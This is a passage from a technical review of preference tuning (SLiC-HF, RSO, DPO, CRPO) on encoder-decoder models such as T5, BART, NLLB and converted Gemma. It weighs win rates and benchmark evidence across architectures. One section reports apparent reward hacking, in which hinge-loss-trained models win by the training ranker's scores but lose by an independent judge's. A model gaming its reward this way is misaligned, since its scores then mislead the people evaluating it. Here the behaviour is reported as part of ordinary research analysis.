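The result that drew the most attention was a comparison between T5-Large and OpenAI's 2020 summarizer, a 6-billion-parameter decoder-only model trained with PPO. Judges preferred the T5-Large summary in 66% of comparisons. Taken at face value, this means a small encoder-decoder model beat a decoder-only model nearly eight times its size.

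But T5-Large relied on a larger ranking model, T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI's policy and reward model had 6 billion each. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues report that smaller T5 ranking and reward models did not converge reliably in their setup. When they replaced the ranking model, which compares summaries in pairs, with an 11-billion-parameter reward model that scored them one at a time, T5-Large's lead over the PPO model shrank to 56% against 44%, which wasn't statistically significant. The ranking model agreed with held-out human judgements 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%, so a small difference in their accuracy may have noticeably affected the policy's performance.

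Length also accounts for some of the lead. The winning T5 summaries averaged 36.9 words, and OpenAI's averaged 33.0. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the two systems were about level.

The baseline was also three years old, and Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's published summaries instead of training their own PPO model, because PPO is difficult to reproduce well. The two SFT models were already about equal before any preference tuning. Judges chose T5-Large's summary 56% of the time, which again was not a significant difference. So the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effects of architecture and pretraining. It does show that an encoder-decoder model with 770 million parameters can learn from preferences well enough to match a much larger RLHF model on one narrow task, provided it has a strong judge.

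The direct variant's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the summaries in OpenAI's data were too unlike what T5-Large would write. They reached 82.92% by using the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, even though the direct variant seems to avoid the need for a judge. A developer without a ranker would have needed another way to decide when to stop training, such as a length limit or regular human checks.

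Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for SLiC-HF, a hundred times lower than the $10^{-3}$ they used for supervised training. Lambert observed that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates on chat models, and the same seems to be true of SLiC-HF on T5.

### RSO: choosing which outputs to compare

DPO's derivation describes the optimal policy $\pi^*$, but the pairs it trains on usually come from somewhere else. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that pairs drawn from $\pi^*$ itself would give a better estimate of it. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but it is the SFT model reweighted by reward, so one can sample from the SFT model and discard outputs at the right rate. Their method, RSO, keeps an output $y$ with probability

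$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates that remain. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value they used, the best candidate always survives, one that scores 0.5 lower survives 37% of the time and one that scores 1.5 lower survives 5% of the time. A very small $\beta$ would keep only the best outputs and trust the reward model completely. A very large one would keep everything and ignore it. Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per post, kept eight, and had the ranking model label pairs of them.

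The policy was again T5-Large and the ranker again T5-XXL. The experiments covered every combination of three sources of preference pairs and three losses: DPO's, SLiC-HF's hinge, and a hinge that measures each probability relative to the reference model. They also included a second task, Anthropic's data on helpful dialogue, which makes this one of the few tests of an encoder-decoder model on chat. The table shows win rates against the SFT target text for DPO's loss, as judged by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model not used in the training.

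| Source of the pairs | Summaries, 770M | Dialogue, 770M | Summaries, 11B | Dialogue, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| SFT model's own samples | 69.0% | 39.6% | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

The sources of preference pairs rank in the same order on both tasks and at both model sizes, but how much the source matters depends heavily on the task. Switching from existing comparisons to RSO added 4 points on summarization and 17 on dialogue for the smaller model, and 1 and 17 for the larger one. The choice of source would seem hardly to matter from the summarization results alone.

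Human raters agreed with the study's three automatic judges, which included PaLM 2-L, that RSO was best, but disagreed with them about second place on summaries. With DPO's loss, the raters chose the RSO summary 48% of the time, the one from the model trained on existing comparisons 21%, and the one from the model trained on its own SFT samples 10%. All three automatic judges had put the model trained on its own SFT samples second. On dialogue, the raters' ranking matched the automatic one, with RSO chosen 31% of the time, the model trained on its own SFT samples 22%, and the model trained on existing comparisons 15%.

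The same experiments help show how far SLiC-HF's automatic win rates may overstate its quality. A T5-Large model trained with nearly the same sample-and-rank recipe as SLiC-HF won 90.2% of the time according to the ranker that supplied its training pairs, 80.2% according to a separate reward model, and 67.3% according to PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues also saw signs of reward hacking with the original hinge loss. When they trained on existing comparisons, the hinge loss beat DPO's loss by 2.6 points according to the training ranker but lost by 7.2 points according to PaLM 2-L. The separate reward model also favored the hinge loss, but it was trained on the same human data as the ranker and may have shared its errors. When the hinge loss used probabilities relative to the reference model, it performed about as well as DPO's loss.

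### BART with two annotators

One project is closer to what a small team could do because it did not use an 11-billion-parameter judge. In *Human-in-the-loop Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*, Chen, Dodda and Yang (2022) tuned BART-large, which has about 400 million parameters, to summarize everyday conversations. They paid two annotators 25 dollars an hour for about 80 hours in total to work through 1,000 dialogues, so the labels cost about 2,000 dollars.

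The annotators highlighted the important parts of each dialogue and compared three pairs of summaries for coherence, accuracy, coverage, conciseness and overall quality. The reward model, also a BART-large, was trained on the comparisons and had one output for each of the five qualities. A second reward, based on the highlights, was higher the more closely a summary's embedding matched the highlighted passages and the less it matched the rest. PPO then maximized a weighted sum of the two rewards with a KL penalty, using 5,000 sampled summaries, compared with about a million in OpenAI's 2020 run.

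Crowd workers preferred the tuned model's summary to the SFT model's for 82% of 200 test dialogues. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, also rose slightly, from 47.3 to 48.3 for single words, whereas it fell in SLiC-HF. The highlights may explain the difference, since annotators tended to mark the same content that the reference summaries covered. They also make it harder to attribute the result to preference tuning, because the crowd workers judged the system that combined the highlight and comparison rewards. The highlight reward alone gave a slightly higher ROUGE score than the comparison reward alone, 47.9 against 47.5.

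The experiment does show that a reward model the size of BART-large can be good enough to use. SLiC-HF's footnote had suggested otherwise, although the two aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues started their reward model from a BART that could already summarize these dialogues, which may have made training easier. The reward model agreed with human preferences 69.8% of the time, against 55.3% for ROUGE. The test pairs appear to have been the ones from the human evaluation. If so, the 69.8% is less impressive, because always choosing the tuned model's summary would have agreed with people 82% of the time.

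Label quality mattered a great deal at this scale. With 400 dialogues, labels from trained annotators brought ROUGE to 47.6, while labels from annotators without that training brought it to 46.3, below the SFT model. The learned preferences also carried over to a different collection of chat messages, where the reward model slightly improved a BART summarizer, from 53.1 to 53.8, without new labels.

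### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a translation model?

Translation researchers used reinforcement learning on encoder-decoder models years before RLHF became standard for chat. Their reward was usually BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. As in the last step of RLHF, the model was trained to increase its reward, but this isn't preference tuning because nobody compared outputs.

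Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward was responsible for the gains. They studied REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, which changes the weights in the direction

$$r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

for each sampled output. Suppose the right next word has a probability of 0.01 and a mediocre one has 0.6. In 20 samples the mediocre word appears about 12 times, and there is only an 18% chance that the right one appears at all. BLEU is never negative, so every sampled word that earns some reward becomes more probable. Early in training, the words that gain are mostly those that were already likely, and the distribution becomes more peaked.

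Choshen and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with realistic starting probabilities over about 30,000 tokens. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten initially most likely tokens and 0 for the rest. Training made the right token the most likely within 100,000 steps if it started in second place, but not if it started third or fourth. If it started lower than fourth, its probability barely changed even after a million steps.

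They then trained a real German-English transformer. Its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with BLEU as the reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1 for every output. A constant reward carries no information about quality, and under the formula for $\pi^*$ it leaves the reference model unchanged. The improvement with the constant reward must therefore have come from a side effect of training, and sharpening was the obvious candidate.

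If that explanation held generally, preference tuning would have little to offer a translator, since the model would be stuck with whatever supervised training had taught it. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the test in two situations. In the first, the reinforcement learning used the same kind of text as the earlier supervised training. Gains were small, about half a BLEU point at best, and a constant reward added almost nothing. In the second, they took a model trained on one collection of text and adapted it to transcripts of talks. The differences were much larger:

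| Training on the new domain | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training (five samples per sentence) | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on reference translations | 29.38 |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any real reward did but didn't change BLEU, which is good evidence that sharpening alone can't explain the gains in the new domain. Subtracting the average reward helped because it gives below-average translations a negative reward, so training makes the model less likely to produce them. Minimum risk training does something similar by comparing several sampled translations of the same sentence.

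Some of the original team suspected a different problem, the size of the vocabulary, in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* (Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues, 2022). They reasoned that a model choosing among tens of thousands of tokens can try only a few of them. When they cut the target vocabulary to 1,000 tokens and trained models for four language pairs, reinforcement learning added 1.2 BLEU points on average, compared with 0.3 with the usual vocabulary. But the small vocabulary made the models worse overall. The German-English model scored 23.2 after reinforcement learning, below the 25.1 that the ordinary model scored before it. They had a more useful result when they kept the full vocabulary and took the output layer's weights from BERT, a pretrained language model in which similar words have similar vectors, so that what the model learned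 about one word also applied to similar words.

The debate doesn't refute the original experiment, but it narrows what can be concluded from it. Sharpening may explain much of a small gain when the reward adds little to what the model learned in supervised training, but a small translation model can learn from a reward that carries new information. This may also help explain why the summarization gains were so large. The Reddit reference summaries were mediocre and judges seldom chose them, so human comparisons had a lot to add, whereas translation models usually learn from better references.

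DPO and SLiC-HF should have an advantage over plain REINFORCE because they train the model to lower the probability of one output in each pair relative to the other, much as subtracting the average reward creates negative examples. A control like Choshen and colleagues' constant reward would still be valuable in preference tuning. Randomly swapping the preferred and rejected outputs in each pair would show how much of a gain comes from the judgements.

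### The same data selection on ALMA and NLLB

In *CRPO*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of preference tuning on decoder-only and encoder-decoder translation models. They developed a way of choosing training pairs for ALMA-7B, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, and then tried it on NLLB-1.3B, an encoder-decoder model.

For each of about 24,000 sentences, the model under training produced 64 translations. Two metrics from the COMET family, neural networks that estimate translation quality, scored each one, and their average served as the reward. The translation with the highest reward became the preferred output. To choose the rejected one, Cui and colleagues looked for a translation that was clearly worse but that the model was likely to produce. One version of their score, CR+, is

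$$K\,\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] + \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

with $K = 50$. Suppose the preferred translation has a log-probability of $-10$. One candidate has a reward 0.10 lower and a log-probability of $-6$, which gives $5 + 4 = 9$. Another has a reward 0.15 lower and a log-probability of $-14$, which gives $7.5 - 4 = 3.5$. The second is the worse translation, but the model would rarely write it, so CR+ selects the first. A variant, CR×, multiplies the two brackets instead of adding them and needs no $K$.

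They compared this with several alternatives. RS-DPO keeps pairs whose difference in reward exceeds a threshold. The MBR method ranks translations by how well they agree with the other candidates. The Triplet dataset contains translations by GPT-4, human translators and an existing model. Quality-based fine-tuning trains on the highest-scoring candidate instead of on pairs. The table gives COMET-22 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over ten translation directions. COMET-22 was not used to choose the pairs.

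| Method | ALMA-7B | NLLB-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 85.59 | 83.62 |
| Quality-based fine-tuning | 85.63 (+0.04) | 82.01 (−1.61) |
| RS-DPO (better setting for ALMA) | 85.53 (−0.06) | 84.06 (+0.44) |
| Triplet | 85.81 (+0.22) | 84.65 (+1.03) |
| MBR, best and worst | 85.89 (+0.30) | 84.47 (+0.85) |
| RSO | 85.98 (+0.39) | 84.66 (+1.04) |
| CRPO with CR× | 86.12 (+0.53) | 84.67 (+1.05) |
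| CRPO with CR+ | 86.18 (+0.59) | 84.69 (+1.07) |

DPO improved both models, and the methods rank similarly, with the same three leading in the same order. The middle of the ranking is less stable. Triplet is fourth on NLLB according to COMET-22 but falls behind MBR according to BLEURT, a metric from outside the COMET family. MBR had an advantage on BLEURT because it used that metric to choose its pairs.

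The gaps between methods did not carry over as well. CR+ beat RSO by 0.20 points on ALMA but by only 0.03 on NLLB, which is too little to justify choosing one over the other. CRPO's particular advantage mostly disappeared, but the broader finding that it helps to choose pairs carefully from the model's own samples held for both models.

NLLB gained nearly twice as much as ALMA on COMET-22, and more than ALMA on the other three COMET metrics. These results don't show that the architecture caused the larger gains, because the models also differed in other ways. NLLB started two points lower, so it had more room to improve, and even after tuning it scored below the untuned ALMA. Cui and colleagues trained only small added weight matrices (LoRA), which had 27.7 million parameters in NLLB and 7.7 million in ALMA. The models also differ in size by a factor of five.

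NLLB lost 1.61 points under quality-based fine-tuning but gained 1.07 under CRPO, which suggests that the rejected translations helped. The positive examples were much the same in both cases. Quality-based fine-tuning trains on the highest-scoring candidate, which is also CRPO's preferred translation, and Cui and colleagues added a supervised term on that translation to DPO's loss. In SLiC-HF, further SFT on the best samples also fell well short of training on pairs. However, a poor choice of settings for the fine-tuning run could have caused part of NLLB's drop.

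Cui and colleagues tuned NLLB with the same $\beta$ of 0.1, learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and batch size of 16 that they used for a 7-billion-parameter decoder-only model. These settings were good enough to produce a gain in NLLB, though they may not be the best ones for it.

### How much is a COMET point worth?

A gain of about one point on COMET-22 doesn't measure how often a reader would prefer the new translation. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, asked professional linguists to rate five strong systems' translations of 200 sentences from English to German and 200 from Chinese to English. The two metrics that Cui and colleagues used as rewards had rank correlations of only 0.27 to 0.41 with the linguists' ratings. For each metric, the translation it scored highest was among those the linguist rated highest less than half the time.

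Metrics can rank translations more easily when the translations differ more in quality, as 64 random samples from NLLB-1.3B probably do. They may be reliable enough to reject bad translations but not to separate good ones from very good ones. If so, preference tuning on metric scores would help a weak translator more than a strong one, which fits the larger gain for NLLB. No human evaluation on the scale of SLiC-HF's supports the NLLB result, so the evidence is weaker for small translators than for small summarizers.

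A gain of this size is not unusual for translation. When Agrawal and colleagues tuned Tower, a decoder-only translator with 7 billion parameters, the best method raised its COMET score by 0.7 points for translation from English and 0.4 for translation into English. DPO alone raised COMET for translation from English but lowered chrF, which measures how many short character strings the output shares with the reference, from 52.3 to 49.9. Adding a supervised term brought chrF back to 52.4. SLiC-HF and both of Cui and colleagues' models also used such a term, so including one seems a sensible default for either architecture, although Liu and colleagues found they could drop it on T5 without doing much worse.

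### Second-hand comparisons

New human comparisons are expensive, so developers would like to reuse those made for other models. SLiC-HF did this successfully with OpenAI's data. The Triplet result is a second success, and it is relevant to the worry that DPO might work poorly when a small model's training pairs come from stronger systems. NLLB gained 1.03 points from translations by GPT-4, human translators and another model, about as much as it gained from its own samples selected by RSO. ALMA gained only 0.22 points from the same data.

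Reusing old data with standard DPO did not help a far larger model. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) tuned a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model on human corrections of older systems' translations. The share of its translations that passed all seven quality checks changed little, falling 0.4 points for Hindi and 0.2 for Turkish, both well within the variation between runs. The model already translated better than the corrected texts in most respects, so the "preferred" outputs were often worse than its own. It gained 14.9 points for Hindi only after the loss was changed to lower the probability of both the original translations and their corrections, and to protect the model's own translations.

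These cases suggest that the value of second-hand comparisons depends on how good the old outputs are relative to what the model writes now. A small model has an advantage because a larger share of the available data is better than its own output. Second-hand comparisons would then be one of the few things that work better at small scale, but nobody has tested this by giving the same old data to small and large versions of one model.

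### Newer work on NLLB and speech

Researchers have only recently begun to apply newer reinforcement-learning methods to encoder-decoder translation models. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) notes that these models dominate translation in production, yet nearly all applications of GRPO to translation have used decoder-only models with at least 7 billion parameters. GRPO takes less compute than PPO because it needs no value function. It samples a group of outputs for each input and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The study applies GRPO to NLLB models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters in 13 languages, training on a single mid-range GPU with source sentences and no reference translations. In concurrent work, Attia and Fikri rewarded NLLB for translations from which it could reconstruct the original English sentence.

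Researchers have also applied preference tuning to speech recognition. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026) uses DPO to train Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder speech recognizer, to transcribe clinical interviews and label who is speaking. It builds preference pairs from the recognizer's failures, much as CRPO looks for bad translations that the model is likely to produce. Judging a transcript is less subjective than judging a summary, so the preferred output can be the correct transcript.

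## What changes when only the architecture differs?

Cui and colleagues found a larger DPO gain in the encoder-decoder NLLB than in the decoder-only ALMA, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining. A cleaner test would be to change one pretrained model's architecture and give both versions the same preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues came close to this test in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*. Their encoder-decoder models beat the decoder-only originals by 5 to 7 points after RLHF. But much of that lead seems to predate RLHF, and one score is missing at each size, so the results don't show which architecture gained more from RLHF.

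### Converting Gemma 2

The encoder and decoder both start from Gemma 2's weights. The encoder loses its causal mask, while the decoder keeps its mask and gains a cross-attention step in every layer. Gemma 2 has no cross-attention weights, so Zhang and colleagues copy the decoder's self-attention weights when the encoder and decoder are the same size. They can't do this for 9B-2B because its encoder and decoder use vectors of different widths, so its cross-attention starts untrained.

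The assembled model needs more pretraining because its encoder was never trained without a causal mask. For the models compared here, Zhang and colleagues used prefix language modelling: they split each text in Gemma 2's pretraining data in half and trained the decoder to continue the first half. The models whose encoder and decoder were the same size caught up with Gemma 2 after tens of billions of tokens, and training continued for up to 2 trillion.

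SFT and RLHF followed the Gemma 2 recipe, with a new learning-rate search. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on the original models, the SFT answers came mostly from a larger model. The reward model was about ten times the size of the policy and geared towards conversation. All the tuning data was in English, and the final step was to average the weights of several tuned models.

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Pretrained | After SFT | After RLHF |
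|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0B | 47.9 | not reported | 39.0 |
| 2B-2B | 4.0B | 49.7 | 46.4 | 46.1 |
| 9B-2B | 10.4B | 55.0 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.3B | 61.7 | not reported | 59.6 |
| 9B-9B | 16.7B | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.5 |

The scores are averages over benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reasoning and translation. The pretrained column covers different tasks from the other two, so the drop from 47.9 to 39.0 doesn't mean that tuning made Gemma 2 2B worse.

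The paired models take about the same computation to run, but the encoder-decoder has twice the parameters. Whether that is a fair match depends on what limits the developer. In *Return of the Encoder*, Elfeki, Liu and Voegele (2025) compared the two architectures at 1 billion parameters or fewer and found that, on edge devices, encoder-decoders had 4.7 times the throughput and produced the first token in 47% less time. A developer who needs fast responses might accept the extra parameters, but one short of memory would want to compare 2B-2B with a decoder-only model of 4 billion parameters. With its embeddings, 2B-2B has about 5.6 billion parameters, so even the smallest encoder-decoder here that went through RLHF is not small if "small" means up to 3 billion parameters.

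### The RLHF step by itself

Within the encoder-decoder models, RLHF changed the average score by −0.3 points for 2B-2B, +1.3 for 9B-2B and +1.6 for 9B-9B. These changes are small, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how easily the score moves. Gemma 2 saves memory by having several attention heads share some of their weights. When Zhang and colleagues gave each head in the 2B-2B encoder its own copy of those weights, the model's initial computation stayed the same, yet after further pretraining and tuning it scored 2.9 points lower, a larger change than any of those from RLHF.

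After fine-tuning on the SuperGLUE tests, the RLHF versions scored 0.3 or 0.4 points lower than the SFT versions at all three sizes. Any effect RLHF has on these models' understanding of text is slight.

But benchmarks like these are a poor measure of preference tuning. Tuning with a reward model geared towards conversation might make a model's answers clearer and more helpful without helping it solve more mathematics problems. *Gemma 2* does include human judgements of the decoder-only models. In 500 conversations that followed set scenarios, raters gave Gemma 2 2B 3.64 out of 5 for user satisfaction, compared with 3.32 for the older and larger Gemma 1.1 7B. The encoder-decoder versions have no such ratings, so RLHF could have improved 2B-2B's conversation a great deal even though its benchmark average fell by 0.3.

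### The missing cell

To compare the effect of RLHF on the two architectures, one has to compare changes rather than final scores. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. Writing $E$ for the encoder-decoder's score and $G$ for that of the decoder-only Gemma, the quantity of interest is

$$D = (E_{\mathrm{RLHF}} - E_{\mathrm{SFT}}) - (G_{\mathrm{RLHF}} - G_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

A positive $D$ means that the encoder-decoder gained more from RLHF. Three of the four scores are available for each pair:

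$$D_{\mathrm{2B}} = (46.1 - 46.4) - (39.0 - G_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = G_{\mathrm{SFT}} - 39.3$$

$$D_{\mathrm{9B}} = (64.5 - 62.9) - (59.6 - G_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = G_{\mathrm{SFT}} - 58.0$$

Whether RLHF worked better for the decoder-only or the encoder-decoder model depends on Gemma 2 2B's score after SFT, which is missing. If this decoder-only model scored 37, RLHF raised its score by 2 points, a change 2.3 points better than the encoder-decoder model's. If it scored 41, RLHF lowered its score by 2 points, and the encoder-decoder model's change was 1.7 points better. Both scores are plausible.

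*Gemma 2* doesn't supply the number either, because it gives scores only for the pretrained and fully tuned models. Even if it did, using that number here would be risky. *Gemma 2* puts the tuned 2B model at 56.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while Zhang and colleagues put it at 49.8. Question format can matter a lot for a model this small. In *Gemma 2*, the 2B model's MMLU scores under 12 combinations of format and scoring method had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. All four scores therefore need to come from the same evaluation.

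### How much of the lead came before tuning?

The 2B-2B model leads Gemma 2 2B by 1.8 points on the pretraining benchmarks and by 7.1 on the later ones. Zhang, Suganthan and Hora (2025) write in *T5Gemma*, Google's announcement of the models, that the adapted architecture "responds more effectively to instruction-tuning". Their two examples are MMLU, where 2B-2B leads by nearly 12 points after tuning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scores 70.7 and Gemma 2 2B scores 58.0.

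Nine tasks appear in both sets of benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues give individual scores from both stages for six of them. These scores allow a rough difference-in-differences comparison across all of post-training (SFT and RLHF together). The table shows the encoder-decoder's lead on each task in points, calculated from the scores in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*.

| Task | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
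|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | −5.1 | +11.7 | +0.2 | +4.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +18.0 | +12.7 | +9.6 | +4.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | +7.0 | +3.8 | +4.4 | +1.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | +11.7 | +12.7 | +5.8 | +4.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | +7.9 | +4.3 | +1.2 | +6.1 |
| MBPP (coding) | +7.0 | +6.2 | +3.6 | +5.6 |
| Average | +7.75 | +8.57 | +4.13 | +4.45 |

On these tasks, post-training widened the encoder-decoder's average lead by only 0.8 points at the smaller size and 0.3 at the larger. Its lead on GSM8K, one of the announcement's two examples, shrank at both sizes. On the other 11 pretraining tasks with published scores, which include trivia and common sense, 2B-2B and Gemma 2 2B scored about the same. So the apparent jump from 1.8 to 7.1 points seems to come mostly from a change of tasks, because the later benchmarks focus more on mathematics, coding and reasoning, where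 the encoder-decoder was already ahead.

MMLU is the exception and the least trustworthy row. In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 51.9 to 49.8 during post-training, but in *Gemma 2* it rose from 52.2 to 56.1. Replacing 49.8 with 56.1 would turn the 0.8-point widening at 2B into a narrowing of about 0.2 points.

This calculation is imperfect because some tests changed format between the two stages (GSM8K went from 5 worked examples in the prompt to 11), and a model that starts with a higher score has less room to improve. Still, it gives little support to the idea that encoder-decoders respond better to post-training as a whole, and it can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of SFT.

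In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained four pairs below 2B, with encoder-decoders of 29 million to 1.6 billion parameters, using SFT but no RLHF. These encoder-decoders also led, by 3.6, 3.1, 4.6 and 7.2 points from smallest to largest. The 7.2-point lead is about as large as 2B-2B's lead after RLHF.

### What else changed with the architecture

Besides changing the architecture, the conversion added pretraining and doubled the number of parameters. Either could account for some of the encoder-decoder's lead.

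Zhang and colleagues checked the first possibility by training Gemma 2 2B on another 6 trillion tokens. Its pretraining score rose from 47.9 to 48.6, compared with 49.7 for 2B-2B, so extra training could explain over a third of the small gap between the two models. They don't report how the further-trained model did after tuning, when the gap is larger.

With a causal encoder, 2B-2B still scored 2.7 points higher than Gemma 2 2B, but this lead is hard to interpret because the two scores come from different stages of training. The 2B-2B model with a causal encoder scored 41.7 after SFT, 4.7 points below the original 2B-2B at the same stage, while Gemma 2 2B scored 39.0 after RLHF. If RLHF changed Gemma 2 2B's score by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, the range seen in the encoder-decoders, the lead at the same stage would be between 2.4 and 4.3 points. The doubled parameter count is an obvious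 possible explanation for the lead, but no experiment isolates its effect.

Matching two models on their pretraining scores wouldn't solve the problem. Across all sizes, Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between scores before and after tuning. Within a single size, the average correlation was only 0.42 and not statistically significant. Larger models do better on both measures, which is enough to produce the high overall correlation, but among models of the same size, pretraining scores are poor predictors of scores after tuning. In the experiment with separate attention weights, for example, the version that scored 2.9 points worse after tuning had scored 0.5 points better before it.

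### A loss on translation

The encoder-decoders did worse on translation, which is one of the main uses of small encoder-decoders. On WMT23, 2B-2B had a BLEURT score of 59.9 after RLHF, compared with 65.2 for Gemma 2 2B. At the larger size, the encoder-decoder scored 71.1 and the decoder-only model 72.0. Even 9B-2B, with five times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, scored about the same as that model, at 65.3.

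2B-2B's weaker translation doesn't seem to come from a general loss of ability in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, it scored 46.8 and Gemma 2 2B scored 26.3. MGSM mostly tests whether a model can understand a question, while translation also requires it to write well, and 2B-2B may be weaker at writing. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate translation scores for the pretrained models, so the weakness could have come from either the conversion or the English-only tuning.

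Weaker translation doesn't appear to be inherent in the encoder-decoder architecture. For T5Gemma 2, Zhang and colleagues converted the newer Gemma 3 models into encoder-decoders, using multilingual data. On WMT24++, a later translation test, the tuned encoder-decoders outscored their Gemma 3 counterparts by 24.6 to 17.5 at the 270M size and by 38.5 to 34.7 at 1B. At 4B they scored slightly lower, 46.5 against 47.0.

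### RedLLM has all four cells, but for SFT

In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang and colleagues avoided the doubled parameter count by pretraining both architectures at the same sizes. They called the encoder-decoder version RedLLM. They tuned both versions on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks with target answers, but did no preference tuning. At equal size, the decoder-only models take roughly twice the computation to train, so this design matches parameter counts, whereas the Gemma conversion matched computation.

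All four scores are available at every size, so a difference-in-differences is possible for instruction tuning. These are average scores with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Size | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only | Difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 26.5 → 31.2 | 26.2 → 30.1 | +0.8 |
| 1B | 27.8 → 47.3 | 32.8 → 41.6 | +10.7 |
| 2B | 30.9 → 51.3 | 35.3 → 51.8 | +3.9 |
| 4B | 30.0 → 56.4 | 38.8 → 57.2 | +7.9 |
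| 8B | 35.1 → 61.3 | 43.4 → 59.0 | +10.5 |

The encoder-decoder gained more than the decoder-only model at every size, by over 10 points in two cases. But from 1B upwards it started well behind, and most of its extra gain only closed that gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder-only models led early mainly because their pretraining more closely resembled the tests. If so, the low starting scores understate what the encoder-decoders could do, and the difference-in-differences overstates how much better they respond to training.

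The encoder-decoder's advantage is more modest in the final scores, where it is ahead at three sizes and slightly behind at two. When Zhang and colleagues let the decoder-only models read their input in both directions during tuning, those models matched or beat the encoder-decoders at every size except 4B, where they trailed by 0.4 points.

An equivalent calculation for RLHF should be less distorted by unequal starting points, because it would begin after SFT, when both architectures can already follow instructions.

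### T5Gemma 2 supplies opposite corners

The T5Gemma 2 results include scores for encoder-decoders that had only light distillation from a stronger model, and for decoder-only Gemma 3 models that had both distillation and reinforcement learning. They don't include scores for encoder-decoders that had both, or for decoder-only models that had only light distillation.

The encoder-decoder still scored higher on most measures. On science, mathematics and coding, it averaged 29.8 against the decoder-only model's 7.8 at 270M, 50.0 against 33.1 at 1B, and 63.1 against 60.9 at 4B. Zhang and colleagues call their scores a lower bound and expect reinforcement learning to raise them considerably. That is a reasonable guess, but 2B-2B's average didn't rise after RLHF.

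The gaps at the smallest size also look inflated. After post-training, Gemma 3 270M's score fell from 23.6 to 10.0 on BBH and from 7.7 to 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. The tests before and after tuning aren't fully comparable, but drops this steep suggest that the model may have had trouble with the answer format. At 4B, where both models handle the tests well, the encoder-decoder model's lead is much smaller, and the decoder-only Gemma 3 did better on HiddenMath, a set of mathematics problems (35.1 against 28.8).

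### How to fill the missing cell

No later study seems to have supplied the missing scores. The T5Gemma 2 release doesn't help, since Zhang and colleagues published only its pretrained models. But Google has released pretrained Gemma 2 2B and 2B-2B models, so an outside team could run the experiment. The team would give both models the same SFT and then the same preference tuning, with a separate learning-rate search for each. Judges would compare each preference-tuned model's answers with those of its SFT version, which would measure preference directly.

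If one of the two models wrote all the outputs in the training comparisons, it would have an advantage, given how much T5 benefited from comparisons of its own samples. Each model could instead write its own outputs for the same prompts, with one judge comparing them all. The team would need about 1,500 test comparisons for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 60% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

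This would still leave the encoder-decoder with twice the parameters. The RedLLM design could address that, because its 4B encoder-decoder has about as many parameters as the 4B decoder-only model and needs roughly as much computation as the 2B one. Preference-tuning all three would show whether the encoder-decoder gains more than both decoder-only models, less than both, or an amount in between, which its size could explain.

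## Do small models gain less from preference tuning?

Small models don't generally gain less from preference tuning. In Anthropic's early experiments, RLHF increased people's preference for a model's answers by about the same amount at every size, although it lowered small models' benchmark scores and raised those of large ones. In a DPO experiment on T5, the 3-billion-parameter model gained more than the 770-million-parameter one, but the test set was too small to establish the difference. In some other experiments, the larger models gained less.

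### DPO on radiology reports

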